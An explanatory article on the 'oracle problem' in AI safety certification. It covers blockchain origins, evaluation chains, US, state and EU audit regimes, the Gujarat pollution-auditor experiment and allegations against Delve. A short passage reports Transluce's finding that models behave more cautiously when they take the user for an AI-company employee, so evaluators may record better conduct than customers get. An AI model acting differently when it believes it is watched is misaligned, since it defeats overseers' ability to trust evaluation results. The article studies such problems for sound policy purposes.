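# The oracle problem in AI safety certification: relying on one evaluator or database to report that a system passed

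## What is the oracle problem, and why does AI safety certification have it?

The oracle problem is that a decision based on an oracle's report can be no more trustworthy than the oracle. An oracle here is a party or data source that reports a fact to people or programs that cannot check it themselves. The name comes from people working on Bitcoin, but the problem arises wherever one party measures and another acts on the result. In AI safety certification, an evaluator (the person or body that runs a safety test) reports that a system passed. Regulators, customers, courts and insurers act on that report, and few of them could repeat the test.

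Suppose a buyer sets aside $1 million to pay an AI developer when its model passes a named safety test. A bank or a computer program can hold the money, but neither can run the test. Somebody has to announce whether the model passed, and if they wrongly announce that it did, the developer still gets the money.

Contracts of nearly this form already trade, though on rankings rather than safety. Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events, has a contract that pays if a named language model holds first place on a public leaderboard at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on a set date. Under the rules for a related contract, Kalshi's *AISPIKE*, the leaderboard's operator is the only "Source Agency", and Kalshi ignores any revision of the scores made after the contract expires, so a correction published the next day would not help people who had lost money. By November 24, 2026, trading in that month's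 markets on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket had reached a combined total of about $1.95 million, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), and both exchanges take the result from the same leaderboard.

### Where the term comes from

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep in common, each running the same rules to decide whether a new entry is valid. This works only if they all reach the same answer. If a program on the chain could fetch a web page, two computers might fetch it a second apart, get different numbers and end up with different records. Caldarelli (2023) recounts in *Before Ethereum. The Origin and Evolution of Blockchain Oracles* that Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, warned of this kind of split. To prevent it, programs on the chain cannot read anything outside their own network.

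In *Contract*, a page of the Bitcoin wiki, the early Bitcoin developer Mike Hearn imagines an old man who wants his coins to go to his grandson when the boy turns 18 or when the man dies, whichever comes first. A transaction can be set to have no effect before a given date, which handles the birthday, but no computer on the network can observe the man's death. In July 2011, Hearn added a solution to the page, a server that he called an oracle. Spending the coins requires signatures from both the grandson and the server, which signs once it has established that the man is dead. If the server signs while he is still alive, the grandson gets the money, and every computer on the network accepts the payment as valid because it follows the network's rules.

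Hearn later told Caldarelli that the word "oracle" was a metaphor, taken partly from the "random oracle" of cryptography. Gavin Andresen, another early developer, called using outside data "cheating" but conceded that all the really interesting contracts he could think of required it. The first working oracle, Reality Keys, opened in early 2014. Caldarelli (2023) interviewed the people involved for *From Reality Keys to Oraclize* and found that it answered only yes-or-no questions and that at first its own team looked up the answers and published them.

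The term "oracle problem" seems to come from a 2014 post by a Reddit user, Dalovindj. *Understanding the Blockchain Oracle Problem* (Caldarelli, 2020) traces the phrase to that post, and Tellor, a project that runs an oracle service, reprints the passage. Dalovindj was thinking of gambling and prediction markets, and wondered how a program could determine, without a trusted party, that the Red Sox had won the night before.

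Academic definitions since then disagree about what makes the problem hard. *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (2021) defines it as how to move real-world data into and out of a blockchain. Caldarelli and Ornaghi (2025), in *Two thousand years of the oracle problem*, define it as an agent's inability to know whether an oracle's information is "authentic and unbiased", and they apply this definition to both ancient Delphi and computers. The second definition is the relevant one here. Engineers have largely dealt with moving the data, but data that arrives intact can still be false. The problem also occurs outside blockchains. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) gives the example of a faulty sensor that records inaccurate data, and treats such trouble as common to digital systems in general.

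Two other uses of "oracle" can cause confusion. In software engineering, a "test oracle" is the procedure that decides whether a program behaved correctly, and the "oracle problem" is the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, dates the term "test oracle" to 1978. An "oracle AI" is a hypothetical superintelligent system that only answers questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested that name, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*.

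### Why an AI safety result is a hard case

Some oracles are easy to check. Caldarelli observed in 2020 that if a program relies on a reported exchange rate, anyone can look up the rate to see whether the report is right. Oracles become a problem when the parties cannot verify the data, and the problem grows with the value of the contract. Slides from QCon London's *The Oracle Problem* give the example of an arbiter who decides where £1,000 goes and can expect a bribe of up to £1,000. For a safety certificate, the equivalent sum is what the developer stands to earn by selling the model, which may be far more than the evaluator's fee.

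In *Trust Without Trusting*, a paper from the Zurich company MolTrust, Kroehl (2026) applies the oracle problem to trust between AI agents. Kroehl argues that a signal that depends on certain conditions is only as trustworthy as the party that measures whether they hold. The proposed remedy is to turn the measurement into a calculation that anyone can redo from public records, so that no single party is the oracle. This is a good solution where the records are public and correct.

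Safety tests mostly fail the first requirement. The developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) confidential. The evaluator keeps the questions secret, because a developer who had them could train the model to answer them. Some tests concern weapons or computer break-ins, so publishing the model's answers would be hazardous. Even with the weights, questions and answers, a hospital deciding whether a model is safe to buy would not have the staff or computing power to rerun the tests. There are decent reasons for the secrecy, but it leaves the relying party with no evidence except the report.

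### Five steps from the model to the register

In an invented case, a developer submits a model to an evaluator, which asks it 500 secret questions. A program marks the answers, the evaluator reports a pass, and a register (the database that stores results or certificates) lists the result. A hospital looks up the entry and buys the model. Five things must be true for the entry to mean what the hospital thinks it means.

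1. The evaluator tested the right model. Developers release many versions of a model under similar names, and the same weights can behave differently with other instructions or with safeguards switched off. A pass for the version in the laboratory is no evidence about a different one in the hospital.

2. The test was secret and sound. If the questions leaked, a high score may show only that the model had seen them. If they were too easy, or about the wrong thing, the score is accurate and useless.

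3. The scoring program marked the answers correctly. This program is a test oracle in the software engineers' sense. Barr and colleagues call such an oracle sound if everything it accepts is in truth acceptable, and complete if it accepts everything that is. In general, they point out, an oracle cannot be both. A safety test needs soundness most, since an unsound scoring program can turn an unsafe model into a pass.

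4. The evaluator reported the result honestly, including any runs that went badly.

5. The register stored the report unaltered, and still shows it when the hospital looks.

A recent audit suggests that the seemingly routine third step deserves more suspicion than it gets. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) examined τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The benchmark's scoring function determines the correct result by resetting the task's database and replaying a reference solution into it, but it never restores the agent's version. The benchmark's own runner avoids this fault because it records the agent's database before the reset. Chen's testing software scored each episode a second time after the session had ended, so it was often grading the reference solution instead of the agent's work.

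The evaluator counted 4,194 database passes over 4,320 episodes. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions against a clean database, the count fell to 2,883 and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 percentage points and changed which agent ranked first. The error arose because two pieces of software were built on different assumptions about what would read the database and when, not because anyone had lied or broken in. A reader who saw only the final percentage could not have detected it.

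Chains of this kind are weaker than their links. Give every step an invented reliability of 98%, meaning that it goes right in 98 cases out of 100 provided the earlier steps did. The chance that all five hold is then

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

or about 90%. Not much hangs on the proviso. If each step fails in 2% of cases overall and the failures never coincide, the chain holds 90% of the time; if they always coincide, it holds 98% of the time; every other pattern lies in between. Improving only some of the steps helps less than one might hope. With two of them perfect and three still at 98%, the chain holds about 94% of the time. With four at 99.9% and one at 90%, it is back to just under 90%.

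Even these figures overstate the chain's reliability, because they don't account for which certificates go wrong. Suppose 1,000 systems apply, 50 of them are unsafe, and the test would catch all 50 if every step held. The chain breaks for 96 applicants, always in the developer's favour. If the breaks are random, about 5 unsafe systems get through, and roughly one certificate in 190 is a false pass (a report that an unsafe system passed). But the developer of a safe system has little reason to bribe anyone. If the breaks happen where developers have a motive to cause them, 96 are enough to cover all 50 unsafe systems. Every applicant then passes, and one certificate in 20 is false. The chain holds for about 90% of applicants in both cases, but in the second a certificate gives no information about whether a system is safe, because certified systems are unsafe at the same rate as applicants.

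### Authentic reports and true ones

Most technical remedies for these problems rely on two tools. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The fingerprint is typically 64 characters long, whether the file is a one-page report or hundreds of gigabytes of model weights. Changing a comma in the report produces a completely different fingerprint. Anyone who recorded the old one can therefore see that the file has changed, but not what changed or why.

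A digital signature ties a file to a signer. The evaluator keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the report. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that report, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature is good evidence that someone who had the private key signed exactly those words.

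A signature shows that a report is authentic, meaning it is the one the evaluator made, but not that it is correct. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, illustrates the difference with Oraclize, an early service that used secure hardware and cryptographic proofs to show that nobody had altered its data in delivery. The proofs could not show that the data had been true in the first place, so he calls the oracle problem epistemological rather than purely technical. *Oracle*, a design note from Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, gives an example close to certification, in which a payment depends on a third party certifying a product's quality. The signature proves who the oracle is, but the program that releases the payment still cannot fully validate what the oracle sent.

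Caldarelli himself offers a reasonable reply, which is that authenticity may be all an employer needs in practice. Anyone can upload a forged diploma from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but only the university can sign one with its key. A signed diploma could still be false, though he finds the idea of a renowned university faking its own diplomas laughable. This seems right about universities, but it depends on their reputation, since the signature only shows which university issued the diploma. A signed safety report is likewise only as trustworthy as its signer, and it is an open question how far to trust an evaluator with a short record and a large customer.

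Someone's interest or interference can make an evaluator's report, or the record of it, unreliable in three ways. Falsification means that the evaluator knowingly reports a result it made up or altered. Capture means that an interested party, often the one paying the evaluator, influences choices such as which test to run or where to set the pass mark, so the report can mislead without containing a false statement. Compromise means that someone steals or alters test data, scoring programs, signing keys or the register, so that an honest evaluator measures the wrong thing or the relying party reads something the evaluator never wrote.

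Checking signatures catches only part of the last problem. The check fails if an intruder edits a signed entry in the register, which alerts the relying party, but an intruder who has stolen the evaluator's private key can sign a false entry that passes. A falsified report also has a valid signature, because the person who falsified it signed it. So does a captured evaluator's report, in which every sentence may be accurate. The scoring fault that Chen measured fits none of the three descriptions. An evaluator who signed the 94.3% would have done so sincerely, with a valid signature.

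## Who reports that an AI system passed, and what depends on the report?

As of December 2026, nobody issues a general certificate that an advanced AI model is safe. Developers have promised to hire auditors, Connecticut will begin approving verifiers in 2027, the federal government vets new models under unpublished rules, and a few research bodies test models by agreement with the companies that build them. A hospital or an insurer could treat a favourable report from any of these as a pass, although most of them don't issue passes.

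Certification normally means that an outside body compares a product with a standard fixed in advance and declares that it passed or failed, and that the result has consequences, such as permission to sell the product. An assessment can stop at describing what the assessor found. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington policy group, uses "third-party assessment" for all outside audits, evaluations and verifications. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A certifier has to pass or fail the system despite that difficulty, while an assessor can explain it in a report.

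### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's xAI) signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company would set up "robust internal controls", bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and form a board committee to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors.

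So the auditor examines the company's controls, and the model only indirectly. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning roughly whether it pursues the goals its developer intended. An auditor could truthfully report that this monitoring works well even if it has just revealed that the company's model is dangerous. A customer who hears only that the company "passed its external audit" would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model is safe.

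The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

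Under these deadlines, an auditor hired in December may wait a month for the standards for judging the controls, and the board committee can hold its January meeting before the auditor has reported anything. A company could meet every deadline even if no one outside it had completed an audit.

The pledges are also voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", while Semafor called the accord "nonbinding" in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Duball found that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. A good audit result doesn't entitle a company to release a model or protect it in court. It may well help with sales, and it could matter more later, since the signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

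How much an auditor can see depends on what each company allows. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish what they found. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

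Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that reserving a right to redact in the first proposal had already "lost the game". That seems too harsh, since some findings are dangerous to publish. But readers of a redacted report can't tell whether a missing paragraph was a security risk or an embarrassment, so they have to trust the company's account of its redactions. Chiodo also argues that auditors mainly need access to people, so an auditor who receives a million documents may get no further than one who receives none.

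Working among a developer's staff may even change what an evaluator measures. The research lab Transluce gave AI models the same tasks while varying the identity it presented to them. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer when the user was presented as an employee of an AI company. If a model identifies an embedded evaluator as a colleague of its developers, the evaluator may record better behaviour than customers will get.

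### Federal testing before release

An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the US government examines the most capable models before the public can use them. According to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, the government gets access up to 30 days before release. The developer cannot choose a different evaluator.

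Lawfare concludes that the voluntary testing arrangement amounts to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. A developer who has seen this has good reason to treat a voluntary test as compulsory.

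The evaluation rules are secret. On August 4, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Smaller developers objected, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the President to publish the framework, in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The administration was still refusing to release it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

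The test questions have to stay secret, but the government can still disclose which dangers it tests for, what counts as failure, and what happens to a model that fails. Without those facts, a customer who learns that a model went through federal review knows only that the government had a chance to object. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants mandatory disclosures and judicial review for any attempt to restrict a model. Disclosure would also help people decide whether to rely on a model that the government did not restrict.

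### Connecticut's verifiers, and the other states

State legislators have taken up a different design, in which government-approved private "independent verification organisations" check AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to check whether developers meet them. The nonprofit Fathom, which wrote a model law for this design, celebrated Connecticut as the first state to authorise a pilot.

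Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a consumer protection law, creates the pilot. It takes effect on October 1, 2027 and ends on March 31, 2031, so no developer holds a Connecticut verification yet. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant describes the harms it wants to guard against and, for each risk, proposes a definition of the acceptable level, the measurements it will use and the targets a model must meet.

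Five approved verifiers could therefore apply five different pass marks for the same risk. The department can refuse an applicant whose targets are too weak, but the act contains no common minimum. An earlier version of the pilot was tied more closely to existing rules. The legislature's research office describes that version as a way to ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy (OLR, 2026). Under the new version, verifiers instead check models against "best practices" for preventing harm.

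A developer applies to a verifier. AI Frontiers expects developers to choose and pay their verifiers under schemes of this kind, which is an obvious conflict of interest. Section 47 gives the verifier no right to see a model's weights or interview staff, so its access will depend on the methods it describes in its application and on what the developer agrees to. The verifier must share data with the department and send it an annual report. It must also require developers to take part in a way that is "transparent to the public", which the section does not define.

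Suppose a verified model gives a patient dangerous advice and the patient sues the developer. If the verification covered that kind of harm, the developer may offer it as evidence. The court can weigh it with the other evidence, but it does not make the developer immune. According to OLR, the developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, materially misled the verifier or ignored a correction that the verifier required. If the attorney general or a state agency brings an enforcement action instead, the verification is inadmissible.

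Verifiers in the pilot may check for data privacy harms, but a court can consider a verification only in private suits over personal injury or property damage. A developer whose model was verified to protect personal data would therefore get little legal help from that verification.

The act addresses some of the ways a certificate can become unreliable. Verifiers need procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, including a change in its training data or intended use, so an old pass should not carry over to a different model. The department can withdraw approval from a verifier whose process is misleading. It can also withdraw approval if a model the verifier passed caused the type of harm the verifier was meant to prevent, and the cause was a material deficiency in the verifier's methods, but this power applies only after someone has been hurt. The department must evaluate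 the pilot by December 31, 2028, 15 months after it starts, which is not long for rare and serious harms to show up.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Developers must also publish transparency reports before they deploy new models. Because the audits are annual, customers may use a new model for months before the next audit.

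Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license verifiers. In California, the Transparency Coalition listed two measures as enacted in late October, SB 813 to develop standards for verifiers and AB 1405 to create a register of AI auditors, but AI Frontiers reports that SB 813 failed. AI Frontiers describes a bill that would have shielded certified developers from liability, while the Transparency Coalition describes one that sets up working groups, so an amended version may have survived. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers who report to federal overseers.

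### METR, the UK AI Security Institute and AVERI

Organizations with no power to approve AI systems have done much of the outside testing so far. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own and whether they might escape human control. It also reviews risk reports that developers, including Anthropic, write about their own models. METR and the developer agree on access case by case, and the developer can decline.

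Those agreements can affect what the public reads. In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR added that this was not true of its other published reports. The approval requirement doesn't show that OpenAI removed anything. METR deserves credit for disclosing it, but readers could not have learned of it from the results alone.

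The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some developers give it access before release, but it is not a regulator. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and said then that the institute's evaluations would not designate any system as "safe" and that the institute would not be responsible for developers' release decisions. A developer that advertised a model as "approved" by the institute would be claiming an approval that the institute doesn't give.

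Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to work out what a good audit of a frontier developer would involve. AVERI does not carry out these audits itself. It has proposed graded levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company. Such a scale would at least let a customer ask how deep an audit went. No such standard is in general use, and Krywko found no agreement on what a rigorous AI audit entails.

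### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for AI systems built for sensitive uses. Developers of the most capable models must run their own evaluations, including adversarial tests, in which people try to make the model misbehave. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The developer picks the evaluator and sends a full report to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may get a summary.

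The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can demand access to the model for the evaluation. As adopted, the Act lets the Commission fine developers of these models from August 2, 2026. The Commission can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model. So in Europe an official body can choose the evaluator and act on a bad result, but the evaluation doesn't produce a certificate even if the model does well.

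The certificates belong to the Act's other branch, which covers "high-risk" systems such as some uses of facial recognition. A "notified body", a private or public tester that a national authority has approved, can examine such a system and certify that it meets the Act's requirements. The developer may usually choose any notified body on the official list. The notified body sees the technical documents and the data, and can get access to the trained model if necessary. A developer that must use a notified body cannot lawfully sell a system that hasn't passed. But most high-risk systems outside regulated products don't need a notified body, because the Act lets developers check the systems themselves. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

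### Which of these is certification?

The European notified bodies offer full certification, but not for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Connecticut's pilot will also offer full certification, but its weakness is that each verifier proposes its own standard. Federal testing has effects similar to a licence's, but it has no published standard and produces no certificate that a customer could look up. The White House accord, the Illinois audits, METR's evaluations and the British institute's tests are all assessments.

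| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Access | Who gets the full result | What follows from a good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | Up to each company | A committee of the developer's board | Nothing formal; perhaps sales |
| Federal testing | The government, which is the evaluator | The model, up to 30 days before release | The government | In practice, release without obstruction |
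| Connecticut pilot, from October 2027 | The developer, from at most five | By agreement with the verifier | The verifier; the state receives data and an annual report | Evidence in some private lawsuits |
| Illinois audits | The developer | Under rules in the act | Under publication rules in the act | The developer has met its duty for the year |
| METR and the UK institute | The evaluator and developer agree | By agreement | The evaluator, and often the developer | Nothing formal |
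| EU code for the most capable models | The developer | By agreement | The AI Office | Evidence of compliance |
| EU notified bodies | The developer, from an official list | Documents and data; the model if needed | The notified body | Permission to sell |

### Many readers, few witnesses

In most of these arrangements, only a handful of people see the evidence, and they report just a conclusion to everyone else. This is partly because qualified evaluators are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, because auditors can't audit a role they don't understand. Developers also want to hire people with those skills. The six signatories of the accord gave themselves four weeks from December 3 to find auditors, and several may well end up with the same firm.

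Each party also sees less than the one before it. The developer has the complete record, and the evaluator sees the part the developer agreed to show. A board committee or a government office may get the evaluator's full report. The public gets a summary, sometimes redacted, and a hospital's purchasing department may see only the word "verified" in a register.

Suppose a model has a dangerous fault that any competent test has a 5% chance of missing. If 1,000 hospitals each ran their own test, and the tests failed independently, about 50 would miss the fault and buy the model. If all 1,000 relied on one evaluator with the same 5% chance of error, there would be a 5% chance that they all bought it and a 95% chance that none did. In both cases, each hospital's risk is 5% and the average number that buy the model is 50.

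If each hospital tested the system separately, about 950 would find the fault, and the other 50 would soon hear about it. But when they all rely on a single evaluator that misses the fault, no hospital has a test result that could contradict the report, and the fault may go unnoticed until a patient is injured.

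## How often do paid testers falsify results, and what stops them?

In the best-measured case, a pollution-audit scheme in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. A reform that changed who chose and paid the auditors, and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements, cut these false reports by about 80%. The 29% rate is specific to Gujarat, but the arrangement behind it, in which the firm under test hired the tester and hardly anyone checked the results, is common.

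### When falsifying pays

An evaluator who cares only about money will falsify a result when

G > p × L

where G is the gain from falsifying, p is the chance that someone detects it, and L is what the evaluator loses if they do.

Suppose an evaluator would gain $50,000 by falsely passing an unsafe model, partly from skipping the tests and partly from the developer renewing its contract. If caught, the evaluator would lose $400,000 in fines and business. Falsifying breaks even when the chance of detection is 50,000 / 400,000, or 12.5%. At 10%, the expected loss is $40,000, which leaves the evaluator $10,000 ahead, while at 20% it is $80,000, which leaves the evaluator $30,000 behind.

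Many evaluators would refuse to lie for any amount of money. The inequality is useful because it shows how much a scheme depends on evaluators' honesty.

A penalty deters only up to the amount that the evaluator can lose. A firm worth $200,000 can't pay a $400,000 penalty, so falsifying a result for a $50,000 gain is profitable unless the chance of detection is at least 25%. If the firm is worth less than $50,000, falsifying is profitable even when detection is certain.

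The most direct way to raise the chance of detection is a back-check, in which a second party repeats part of an audit to test the first auditor. If a regulator back-checks a random 20% of reports and has no other way to catch a false one, the chance of detection is at most 20%, and lower if the back-checks miss some false reports. Deterring the evaluator in the example requires a chance above 12.5%, so the back-checks would have to expose more than 62.5% of the false reports they examine (20% × 62.5% = 12.5%). Habitual falsifiers run a bigger risk, since someone who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one back-checked.

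### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat ordered industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. Despite these safeguards, the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a formal review.

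Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. An auditor charging the lower price could hardly have taken all the required measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). A random draw put 233 plants under new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before.

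The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants, and the plants had to accept the choice. They paid the auditors from a central pool at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Technical staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by visiting unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, judged against the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

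Late in the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this could happen. This let them compare ordinary auditors' reports with the plants' actual chimney emissions.

The clearest results are for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the back-checkers reported 59%.

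The back-checkers didn't find the auditors' cluster of readings just below the limit, as they would have if plants had been meeting the limit as cheaply as possible. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor has no obvious reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, except that making up an unremarkable number is cheaper than measuring. So some auditors probably never took the measurements, rather than taking them and hiding bad results.

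The new rules made the auditors much more truthful without making them fully honest:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The last row comes from comparing the share of readings that auditors and back-checkers reported as within the limit. Across all pollutants at plants under the old rules, back-checkers put that share at 56%, and auditors put it about 29 percentage points higher. Duflo and colleagues treat this gap as false reporting and estimate that the new rules shrank it by 23 points.

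Part of the gap may have come from plants running their filters harder on audit days rather than from auditors lying, since plants knew when the auditor was coming but the back-checks were unannounced. But plants under the new rules also knew their audit dates, and the gap there was far smaller, so preparing for the audit can't explain most of it.

The reform changed how individual firms reported, so bringing in more honest firms can't fully explain its effect. Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked under both sets of rules. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. A licensing exam for auditors would have done little about this, since firms' behavior depended on who had hired them and who might check.

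Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the fall. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

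The researchers also tried a more obvious remedy, sending government inspectors more often. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives preliminary results. Inspections roughly doubled, from two to four a year, and the regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest that several steps still separated an inspector's visit from the threat of punishment. The best estimate was a fall in pollution of about 0.1 standard deviations, too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance, so the result doesn't prove that inspections are useless.

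### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because every plant under the new rules got all three together. The sample was too small to test them one at a time.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still attracts customers, and back-checks alone are a weak deterrent. Without back-checks, an auditor can collect a higher fee and still take a bribe. Random assignment at the old prices would leave auditors unable to afford the measurements. The argument is persuasive as economics, but nobody has tried these partial reforms to test it.

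The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. The accuracy bonus started only in the second year. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. Since the bonus began for everyone at once, something else could have caused the jump. The researchers also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a back-checker had recently visited one of their clients in that group. The auditors had probably realised that someone might now check those plants too.

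The bonus can't have been the only reason reporting improved. The researchers estimated that taking real readings instead of inventing them cost an auditor an extra 26,000 rupees per plant. The highest and lowest pay rates differed by only 17,500 rupees, so an auditor who invented everything and received the lowest rate would still have kept 8,500 rupees more per audit than one who took real readings and received the highest. Reporting had also improved in the first year, before the researchers penalized inaccuracy. Presumably, auditors feared that the regulator would strike them off or that they would get no plants the following year. The reform had also removed much of the gain from lying, since a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it.

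The old scheme had a serious penalty but almost no chance of detecting falsified results. Connecticut's power to withdraw approval from a misleading AI verifier could have the same weakness if nobody repeats the verifiers' tests.

### The Delve allegations

Security audits of software companies resemble AI evaluation more closely than smoke measurements do, but the evidence that auditors falsify results is much weaker. The best-known recent case rests on allegations that the accused company denies.

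Many business customers won't buy software from a company without a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the company's security controls. A "Type II" report covers how the controls worked over a period, such as three months. Delve, a start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (The Tech, 2026) reports that Delve reached a valuation of $300 million and that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator quietly dropped it after it was accused of fraud.

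In March 2026, an anonymous employee of a Delve customer alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without real testing (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The main evidence is a publicly accessible Google spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of clients' reports.

DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. That alone is weak evidence of fraud, because the sentence comes from the section in which a company describes its own systems, and a consultant may legitimately help write that section from a template. DeepDelver also claims that the reports were nearly identical throughout, apart from a few details such as the client's signature, a short company description and some diagrams.

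The auditors' own section is more worrying, because all 259 Type II reports contained the same conclusions, including a sentence with a missing word. According to every report, the auditor could not test whether the client deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left during the period. If each client independently had a 95% chance of losing no customers in three months, which seems generous, the chance that none of the 259 lost a customer would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or less than one in 500,000. Even at 99%, it would be about 7%.

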